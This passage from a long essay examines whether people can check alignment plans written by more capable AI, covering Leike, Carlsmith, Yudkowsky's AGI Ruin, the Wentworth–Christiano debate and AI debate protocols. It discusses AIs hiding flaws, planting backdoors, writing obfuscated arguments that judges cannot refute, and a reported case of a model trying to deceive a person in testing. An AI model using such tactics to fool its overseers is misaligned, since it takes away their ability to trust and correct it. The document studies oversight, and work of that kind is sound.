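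He also explained why false acceptances matter much more than false rejections. A company can make up for rejecting good proposals by paying for more computing power to generate others. For example, the judge from the first section accepts 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones when one plan in five is good. If the judge becomes strict enough to accept only one bad plan in a thousand, and discrimination stays the same (d′ = 1.37), the judge will accept only about 4% of the good plans.

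| | Usual threshold | Strict threshold | Strict threshold, more plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Good plans accepted | 160 | about 8 | about 170 |
| Bad plans accepted | 240 | about 1 | about 16 |
| Share of accepted plans that are good | 40% | about 91% | about 91% |

By generating twenty times as many plans, the company makes up for all the good ones it lost by being strict, and the odds that an accepted plan is good are just above the 10 to 1 that the head of safety needed. At the usual threshold, generating more plans would leave the share of accepted plans that are good at 40%.

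But someone has to review 20,000 plans, and more computing power can reduce the amount people have to read only if AI can do part of the reviewing. The calculation also assumes that the plans the judge rates highest are usually good. If errors in judgement are heavy-tailed, or if a plan's faults make it more attractive, a strict judge may mostly select the plans whose faults are best hidden.

Leike hoped that AI assistants would improve discrimination by pointing out flaws for people to confirm. In one experiment he cited, a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. He found this encouraging because the task was not hard for people and the model was not superhuman, though he suspected the evaluators may simply not have been very careful. An improvement of that size would not be enough for the reviewers in the previous section, who would go from catching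 10% of subtle errors to catching 15%.

Leike was less confident that checking is easier when an AI has designed the plan to deceive. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible could approve the training program without noticing the problem. If reviewers are afraid to run a program because of what it might do, Leike thought that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

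### Which kinds of research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. Some research aims to improve a score, such as how rarely a model cheats on programming tasks, and anyone can see whether the score has improved. Much of the rest resembles biology or physics, where researchers run experiments, propose explanations and test the predictions that follow. Mathematical proof also makes research easier to evaluate. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging these kinds of research.

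He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where experiments and proofs don't help much and people can only think about whether an idea is right. His examples include overall safety strategies and dangers that nobody can yet study directly. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future work this way, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith defines the category by how people can check an idea, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because astronomers could test its predictions.

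The cheaper safety test falls partly into each category. The company can find out by experiment whether the test detects faults that staff have planted in a model. It must rely much more on argument to judge whether that success would carry over to a more capable model that hides faults of its own. Carlsmith also counts a full safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough to use, as conceptual work. But he points out that rocket engineers make such cases without much philosophy, because they have enough experience to extend what they know to a new design.

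He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve methods of judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and count how many a judge catches with AI help. They could also train an AI on problems that people can check, then see whether it behaves as well on slightly harder ones. One reader doubted that the second method would work, even with an AI that wasn't scheming. An AI that had learned to produce whatever looks good to people would also do well on the easier problems, where people can tell whether an answer is good. Its flaw would appear only on problems that are too hard to check.

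The main objection in the comments was that experiments depend on conceptual work too. One commenter looked up how long cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found one estimate of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the two experiments would confirm both figures. The commenter thought one experiment was not measuring reabsorption, because the chemicals can leave the gap between cells before any cell reabsorbs them, a possibility someone has to think of before anyone can test it.

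Carlsmith answered that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can test it. The commenter replied that people can verify a mistake the AI points out, but not its assurance that there are none. This seriously limits evaluation by searching for flaws, because a judge who finds none may have missed one. Carlsmith thought that the same difficulty would arise in automating other sciences, and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to overcome it. But another commenter pointed out that a company can judge much of an AI's work by waiting to see whether it makes money. The head of safety cannot safely wait to see whether a dangerous model passes the cheaper test.

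Some researchers want to make more of alignment research measurable. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed this for auditing, which means investigating a model for signs of misalignment. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that great science comes from new ways of understanding the world, and that researchers can't use a score to compare these with the old ones.

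### Leike's position in 2026

Leike had moved to Anthropic by January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*. In the previous year, his team had devoted much of its scalable oversight research to supervising hard tasks with no clear measure of success, among which he counted alignment research. He reported little progress and could not say why.

Even so, Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. Researchers had found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. In automated auditing, for example, one AI tries to get another to misbehave and a third scores the result. He also expected researchers to be able to understand the work of an AI about as capable as themselves, since it would be working in their own field. If the AI was poor at choosing experiments, it could run a great many, keep the interesting results and replicate them.

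This is a narrower case than the one Leike made in 2022. It depends less on people being good at evaluating research in general and more on their finding parts they can measure. Someone still has to judge the measures, which is the same problem the head of safety faced. Leike called automated auditing the best measure available but very imperfect. He also reported that one kind of serious misbehaviour had fallen to almost zero in tests of Anthropic's models since September 2025. Six months after he wrote, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person during AISI's test. Leike also warned that many current methods will not work the same way once people can no longer understand what their models are doing.

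A reader raised a problem that could appear sooner. An AI doing research constantly makes small judgements, such as what to plot or which patterns to report, and people cannot check them all. Human scientists catch many such mistakes because different groups make different ones, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Repeating an experiment, as Leike suggests, would catch a careless slip that affects one run in five, because the slip would affect three runs in a row less than 1% of the time. But if every copy makes the same mistaken assumption, all three runs will give the same wrong answer.

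## The view that people cannot check an advanced AI's plans

If every copy of a model makes the same mistaken assumption, a person with enough time and the right question could still notice it. But Yudkowsky thinks that even the most careful reading would not be enough to check a plan from a much more capable AI. He argued this in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any kind of intellectual work.

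### Plans that use facts the judge lacks

Yudkowsky makes this argument in points 28 to 30 of the list. An AI that is better than people in some field considers options they don't think of, so they cannot reproduce its search in their heads (point 28). Its plans act on a world that nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell from reading a plan whether the results will be good (point 29). A plan that people could not already carry out must use something that the AI has worked out and they have not, even if it is only that these particular steps lead to the result they want. People therefore don't know enough to work out everything else the steps will do (point 30). Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in that field.

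Later in the list he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. The design is correct and complete, but the reader cannot see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws nobody knew at the time.

Yudkowsky expects that once one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to do so about two years later. He therefore thinks an AI must be able to carry out a "pivotal act", a single very large task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He thinks no plan is both powerful enough to stop everyone else and simple enough for people to check beforehand.

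The argument needs four premises:

1. A plan worth having uses facts that the judge lacks.
2. Its effects depend on parts of the world that the judge cannot trace.
3. A judge in that position cannot tell whether the plan is safe, even with an argument for it.
4. If the judge is wrong, nobody gets a second try.

Christiano and others who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly accept that advanced AI will know things that people don't, but they deny that this prevents people from judging its plans. Someone who could not factor 8,051 can still confirm that it equals 83 × 97. Similarly, an AI that has discovered a fact can explain it and suggest an experiment to confirm it, so that the people judging its plan know it too.

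Yudkowsky could answer that a multiplication has no effects in the world to trace, and that an AI with bad aims would choose its explanations to mislead. But point 30 requires people to understand all of a plan's effects, which is a very demanding standard. He says himself that people could not meet it for plans from an untrustworthy person as clever as they are. Companies often approve clever people's plans without meeting it, because they have some reason to trust the planner and can usually recover from a mistake.

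Some critics also doubt that a small group would need to take one decisive action, called a pivotal act. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records the views of eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team, one of whom said in the discussion that most thought such an act was unlikely to be necessary. If they are right, AI could help through many smaller plans, and people could test each one before relying on it.

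Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out how to align AI within a hundred years. If they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So people could use ideas they would never have found in time, provided they knew the ideas worked. An AI might write the same textbook, but it might also write a convincing false one, and on his argument readers could not tell which they had.

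### Counting the plans that look good

In the discussion of Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter used numbers to explain why a reviewer's approval is not enough. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 10,000 bits, which is about 200 words. Suppose that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, that 2²⁰⁰ of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising ones would work. If an AI picks a promising proposal at random, the probability that it works is:

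2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 1 / 2¹⁰⁰

About one in a million trillion trillion of the promising proposals works. Each bit of selection halves the number of texts that remain, so narrowing the promising proposals to the ones that work takes another 100 bits. Selecting more strictly for how good a proposal looks cannot provide those bits, because all 2²⁰⁰ proposals already look good. The commenter thought the 100 bits could plausibly come from somewhere else.

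Wentworth made the same argument about ten-page documents. He argued that each complicated requirement exponentially shrinks the huge set of possible texts, so only a tiny share of the proposals that look good would actually be good. He thought this would be true even if the reviewer had help.

In this example, the reviewer's approval is strong evidence that a proposal works. Among coherent texts, the odds that one is a working proposal start at about 1 to 2⁹⁰⁰, and the reviewer's approval raises them to about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. That is a likelihood ratio of 2⁸⁰⁰, while the head of safety needed only a little over 40. An approved proposal still almost certainly does not work, because the starting odds are so low. They are that low because the example assumes an author who picks at random among texts that look good.

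Real authors may not work like that. Nearly all the possible reports of a football match that would convince someone who missed it are false, because many scores are believable and only one is correct. A reporter who watched the match can still easily write a true report.

Christiano objected that the counting argument applies equally to human authors, since most of the texts a person could write to impress a reviewer are also wrong. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the research to people without a conscience and ask whether they would find it easier to cheat or to do the work. He expected that doing the work would soon become easier if the review was thorough. He also thought that a person's skill at evaluating proposals must matter a great deal, whereas the counting argument gives nearly the same answer for any reviewer who isn't almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that this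 was the crux of their disagreement.

Another comment gave figures for longer reviews. Perhaps 2³⁰⁰ proposals, good or bad, would convince a reviewer during training, while 2²⁵⁰ would convince Christiano after a day's thought, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. If 2¹⁰⁰ of them work, only one in 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) of the proposals that convince him after five years would work. Because the figures are invented, they show only that a longer review could help enormously and still not be enough.

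Wentworth answered that human authors do not select proposals only for how good they look. People can observe their own reasoning and judge whether to trust it, and if they set it out clearly, their readers can judge it too. It is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than to fake a conclusion. Wentworth thought this protection would be much weaker with an AI, which probably reasons very differently from people and might find it easier to invent reasoning that people could follow than to reason that way itself.

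This answer preserves the counting argument in a narrower form, which applies to an author that cares only about approval and much less to one that is trying to be right. An AI trained heavily on reviewers' ratings is closer to the first. One commenter suggested training an AI to imitate human researchers instead, which would give its proposals roughly the same mix of good and bad as theirs and could still speed up research a good deal. The counting argument also treats all promising proposals alike. In the bell-curve model of selection, the best-looking plans were better than average, so selecting plans by how good they looked did favor better ones to some extent.

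### Easy programs and hard ones

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth questioned the mathematical support for Leike's principle. The belief that Leike cited concerns NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It therefore means only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy, and it implies nothing about other problems.

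His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a single word and ends, but there is no general method for determining whether any given program halts.

Christiano replied that the example compares producing an easy instance with judging a hard one. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, but telling whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies is very hard. A customer who receives that pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can reject it. Another reader suggested demanding a proof with every program and rejecting any proof too hard to follow.

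People already use this strategy of rejecting what they cannot easily check. As one reader pointed out, most websites do not let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They offer a simpler format in which visitors can do less damage. The head of safety could likewise refuse any test whose workings the company's staff could not follow. Some of the best plans may be among those rejected. Yudkowsky thinks all the plans that matter would be, so the reply works only if some worthwhile plans are easy to check.

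Wentworth thought that rejecting doubtful cases would not help against an opponent, because the opponent would look for a bad program that seemed clearly fine. Christiano answered that someone else could point out the trick. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. He asked for an example of a security flaw that is still hard to confirm after someone points it out.

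Wentworth said that the lack of examples proved little, because people would not notice the ones that existed. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that jurors sometimes cannot tell when a lawyer has exposed an error in the other side's case. Another reader thought juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as unclear instructions. Christiano replied that people can study cases where the truth eventually comes out, and look there for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. For example, if nobody can follow Alice's explanation of a security flaw, she can prove her point by breaking into the system.

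Christiano has the better case for software, because people can test whether an attack works. The head of safety has no comparable way to check a claim that the cheaper test would miss a more capable model. Some properties are also hard to check even when the whole plan is visible. One reader's example was a requirement that a plan contain no hidden message. Finding a message would show that the plan violates the requirement, but someone who finds none may have looked for the wrong code.

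They also disagreed about how good a reviewer has to be. Wentworth remarked that if missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. Christiano said that nobody would feel competent to write one either. Both can be right, since reviewing can be easier than writing and still be too unreliable, as when mathematicians missed the error in Kempe's proof.

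### Defects that buyers never notice

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would usually find an avoidable flaw that he would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers gain nothing by fixing such flaws because buyers don't know to look for them. He expected alignment research delegated to AI to have the same kind of flaw.

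His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which he and Christiano had argued about at length. The machine gets rid of heat by blowing indoor air out through the hose, and warm outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. A buyer who feels cold air coming out of a single-hose machine may never find out about the leak. Wentworth also criticised the energy ratings that are supposed to help buyers compare machines.

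Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the actual claim is that checking is easier than making. Flaws that buyers missed in a refrigerator mattered little to Shah unless those buyers would find it easier to build a better one from scratch. He thought the air conditioner example had very little bearing on alignment. Another reader said anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a bottle is watertight without being able to make either.

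Wentworth replied to the chair example that he had often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only later realised that the screen was at a bad angle. The chair had passed the check that buyers make and still did harm. This suits his argument better than the air conditioner example, where the machine cools the room less well than another design would and the buyer loses some money and comfort. The head of safety can accept a mediocre test, but not one with a serious flaw that nobody thinks to look for.

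In the discussion, Wentworth narrowed his position to the claim that people cannot safely leave an AI system's alignment to AI if their survival depends on even one property of the system that is hard to verify. His candidates for such a property included whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations as ours does. Another participant replied that people can detect some forms of deception, and that developers who kept finding the simple forms could change their training methods before worse ones appeared. On that view, people need not verify every property directly if the ones they can verify are good evidence about the rest.

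Wentworth thought Christiano was almost certainly wrong about how easy checking is. He still thought there was a real chance that people could successfully leave most alignment work to AI, though he did not expect it to work in most cases.

### How long it took to recognise a secure cipher

Leike feared that if people could not evaluate alignment proposals, nobody could convince anyone else to adopt a good one. In the 2022 discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, worried that people were more likely to be too easy to convince, because they tend to accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. He cited the histories of philosophy and cryptography as evidence.

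Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than discovering it. He thought many of the failures Dai had in mind involved fairly obvious gaps, which researchers would have investigated with cheap AI labour.

Dai then asked how long people had taken to learn what a good cipher is. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, became a US standard in 2001. To judge it, cryptographers first had to discover the kinds of attack it must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how changes in a message alter its encrypted form. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort of learning how to judge such ciphers. He added that nobody can prove even now that AES is secure, and that if people ever learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one would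 be trivial in comparison.

DES, the cipher that was the previous US standard, illustrates his point. In *Re: FUD about CGD and GBDE*, a message to a software mailing list, Steven Bellovin (2005) explained that its designers had built it specifically to resist differential cryptanalysis, a technique unknown in public research at the time. Outsiders who studied DES could read the whole design but, much like Yudkowsky's reader in the thirteenth century, did not know the reason for an important part of it. In this case, the part they could not explain made the cipher safer.

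Dai and Christiano were partly measuring different things. Dai counted all the work of learning to judge ciphers, while Christiano compared the work of judging one cipher with the work of inventing it, given what people already know. Cryptographers can use what they have learned on every new design, which helps Christiano's case in a mature field. Dai's comparison is more relevant to alignment, a young field whose researchers may not yet have found their equivalent of differential cryptanalysis. Dai thought that cryptography was easier than alignment, and that philosophy might be a better comparison.

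Newer evidence comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, at a cost of roughly $100,000 each. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, the model found, developed and verified an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. The other was on a weakened version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but still far too slow to run.

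| | HAWK | Weakened AES |
|---|---|---|
| Time the AI needed | About 60 hours | About a week |
| How people checked the attack | By running it on a small version | By working through the mathematics |
| Difficulty of checking | Much easier | Two researchers needed nearly a month |

The HAWK result supports both men. Expert reviewers had missed a serious weakness for two years, as Dai would expect. Cheap AI labour then found it, and anyone could confirm it by running the code, as Christiano would expect. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, adds that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly extended well-known tools. The attack did depend on a new fact, however. According to Anthropic, earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would allow an attack, but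 they had not settled whether anyone could find one.

People took about four times as long to check the AES attack as the AI took to find it, partly because the researchers were not experts in cryptography. Checking was probably still easier for them than finding the attack, since they would hardly have found it themselves in a month. But that does not help much if an AI can produce results faster than people can check them. The blog post also warns that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones.

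### What would count against this view

If the counting argument is right, the more an AI selects for approval, the fewer of the approved plans will work. The argument would be wrong about a given kind of plan if a company trained an AI hard on reviewers' ratings, carried out a random sample of the plans the reviewers approved, and found that most of them worked. Wentworth called his claim about household goods "very testable" but said that testing it would take a lot of work, because it would mean researching many ordinary objects in depth. He would be wrong if most of those objects had no defect worth paying to fix.

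Yudkowsky's argument is harder to test. The best evidence against it would be judges who could still tell good plans from bad ones as the AIs writing the plans became far more capable than the judges, including when researchers told the AI to hide a fatal flaw. The plans would have to rely on facts new to the judges and have effects in the real world, and the judges would have to decide before anyone carried out the plans. The HAWK attack relied on new facts but doesn't meet the other two conditions, since people confirmed it by running it on a small version, where a mistake would have done no harm.

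Even a long run of such successes would not refute Yudkowsky, because *AGI Ruin* also argues that many problems will first appear when an AI is already dangerous. Judges could do well in every safe experiment and still fail with a dangerous AI. Shah is more hopeful. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he accepted that there is some risk of this kind when AI becomes powerful enough to take over, but he thought researchers could already work on overseeing superhuman systems and improve their methods by trial and error. Success in those trials would be stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's view if he had said beforehand how capable an AI must be before he expects human judges to fail.

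## The view that rival AIs should attack each other's arguments

When Wentworth worried about bad programs that look fine, Christiano answered that someone else could point out the trick. Another AI could do this. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AIs argue against each other and a person decides who wins.

Both AIs see the same question, for example whether a company should adopt a certain plan, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss. The company trains both AIs to win, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. After training, it can skip the debate and just ask for an answer, because the AI should have learned to give answers it could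 defend. Debate gives the opposing AI a reason to point out a plan's faults, which an AI writing a plan for approval would gain nothing by mentioning.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of debate. If the claim is true, they hope that the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggested measuring this by how accurate the most persuasive answer is under a given set of rules. The 2018 paper includes one small test, with a program as the judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. More recently, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports some success in training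 language models this way on mathematics problems.

### A debate about the cheaper test

Suppose one AI, Alice, defends the plan to adopt the cheaper safety test, and another, Bob, argues for keeping the slow one. Alice points out that the two tests agreed on all twelve models. Bob objects that none of the twelve was hiding anything. Alice replies that the seventh model was an exception, because staff had trained it to hide cheating. Bob answers that staff did this a week after the tests, so both tests used the ordinary version. To check this, the head of safety only has to compare two dates in the company's records.

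That takes a minute. To judge the original ten pages, the head of safety had to think to ask what sort of models the twelve were, whereas here Bob had a reason to raise the question.

Refuting an argument for a plan normally leaves open whether the plan is good. In a debate between two strong AIs, a refutation is better evidence against the plan, because the AI defending it would have used a better argument if it had one. An AI that switches to a new argument halfway through therefore loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every way the game could continue. Nobody could examine all of those continuations, but a single game between strong players is evidence about them, and a beginner can count the score.

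The debate should end when neither AI thinks it can change the judge's mind again, not as soon as the answer seems clear to the judge. The head of safety might have rejected the plan after Bob's first objection, or accepted it after Alice's reply, and in each case the other side still had something to say.

Debate also needs facts that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. If the company had no reliable records, Alice and Bob could only have contradicted each other about the dates.

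### Why one check can be enough

Counting prime numbers shows how much a limited judge can settle. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge cannot count them, but can add and can tell whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and her rival Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether Alice is right about it. If she had started with the correct figure of 78,498, she could have given correct figures in every round, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

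No computer could check every number of up to 100 digits, but a debate about how many are prime would take only about 333 rounds.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle problems that are quick to solve. A judge who sees a proposed solution can also settle those in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Each further turn in a debate takes the same judge to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. With perfect play, Alice wins if:

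∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question, each x is a statement, and H is the judge's verdict, where 1 means that Alice wins. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge sides with her whatever Bob says.

If debates can be longer for longer questions, within reasonable limits, a quick judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is playing perfect Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving, Christiano and Amodei present the result as an analogy, since they do not expect real AIs to debate perfectly.

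Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge needs to read. Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob gives the number of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, Alice's result for the step, and the two earlier results that it depends on. For a computation of m steps, this comes to:

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(m) + 3

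A bit is one yes-or-no answer. A computation of a million steps needs about 23 bits, and doubling its length adds only one more. But this assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step is wrong.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague claim and later give it whichever meaning was most convenient. When the debaters are AIs, the company can counter this trick by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the claim and letting the opponent question the copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since.

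Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Alice says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since Bob might convince the judge that his own proof that the number isn't prime is much easier to check. But in the physics debates, they saw no way to tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones.

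Alice can build such an argument for any false conclusion F. She chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob has to find out whether A is true to know which. Alice can defend each claim in the same way using another uncertain statement, which gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

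Suppose Alice's case for the cheaper test has 10,000 steps, each a judgement about what one answer from a model shows. Ten of them are wrong, which is enough to overturn the conclusion. Bob has seen many similar tests fail and is rightly confident that this one will too, but he doesn't know where the errors are. If the head of safety checks 100 steps at random, the chance of missing all ten errors is:

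(1 − 10/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A clean sample is therefore very weak evidence that the argument is sound. Sound arguments always produce a clean sample, but unsound ones also do so 90% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

| Steps checked (of 10,000) | Chance of missing every error if 10 steps are wrong | Chance if 1,000 steps are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | under 0.01% |
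| 1,000 | 35% | almost zero |
| 2,600 | 5% | almost zero |

The last column applies to an argument whose conclusion is false only if at least a tenth of its steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, checking 100 random steps will almost certainly find an error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust debate only when random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because only many flaws together would make it fail. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

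If the head of safety rejected every long argument that Bob says has an error, Bob could defeat any long argument, sound or not, just by saying so. Someone with a sound argument of 10,000 steps could not easily prove its soundness either, because the judge would find only correct steps when checking it, and almost every step of Alice's argument is also correct.

Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long. Two examples each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. If a conclusion depends on 30 claims all being true, and a judge's doubts about them are independent, a judge who is 96% sure of each claim should be only 29% sure of the conclusion. Being 99% sure of each would raise this to 74%.

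Readers asked whether Bob could instead argue that Alice's whole argument looks suspicious. A reply below the post called this the obvious next step, but noted that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that such a suspicion is hard to explain to a judge. Debate is better suited to knowledge gained by reasoning step by step.

One solution is for the AI to write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. For arguments written this way, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest AI can always win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI can judge, yet too long for the AI to write out in a form people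 can judge.

### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) found a method that doesn't require writing out the whole argument or having Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice picks one where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

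Alice scores points at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. In later rounds, she scores by showing that his estimates are inconsistent with one another or, at the end, with the person's verdict. She gains more when his error is larger, but only if she correctly said whether his estimate was too high or too low. The points at stake increase each round.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice chooses is probably true, so his 90% estimate that it is true is off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same tactic in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Her obfuscated argument therefore gains her very little.

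The researchers proved that an honest Alice can win against any opponent if the argument is stable and she can divide her claim into smaller ones whose answers she knows. They also proved that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average score low with computing power comparable to hers, even if neither of them can find the flaw.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

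P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ (rho) means the argument is robust. In the paper's example, the question is whether most of 99 studies find that a drug works. If 66 do, about a quarter of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single error would change the answer, so ρ is 50. In Alice's 10,000-step case, ρ would be 10,000 if any one error could overturn the conclusion.

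If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this necessary, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Leike thought that a company could tolerate rejecting many good plans, but under this protocol it would reject every good plan that lacks a stable argument, however many plans it generated.

The conditions are also strict. If ρ is 4 and Alice divides her claims three levels deep, one theorem guarantees that she will answer more than 95% of questions correctly at the game's equilibrium. But she must have a stable argument for all but about one question in 25,600, and must know the answers to the argument's parts equally often.

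The original proof had a hidden flaw in its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected it, and the revised paper is dated July 2026, about 13 months after the original. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

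The three researchers who corrected the proof then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a version of it in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose one part to examine further. Suppose she falsely claims that most of 99 papers support her, and counts 66 in her favour. At most 49 actually support her, so she has miscounted at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a miscounted paper.

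If the claim about each paper depends on 99 more claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, Bob has at least a one in 64 chance of ending at a claim that a person can recognise as false. Repeating the debate 300 times, with one human judgement each time, would catch Alice about 99% of the time. Checking every claim at the bottom would take about 970,000 judgements.

The new protocol works for each individual question, whereas the 2025 one guarantees only a good average, which is less useful to a head of safety deciding on one plan. But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for people's answers but can't use any knowledge of how they reach them. When ρ is 10,000, as in Alice's long case, finding the flaw takes roughly as much work as checking every step. The judge of the million-step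 computation needed only 23 bits because Bob already knew where to look.

### When judges are reliably wrong

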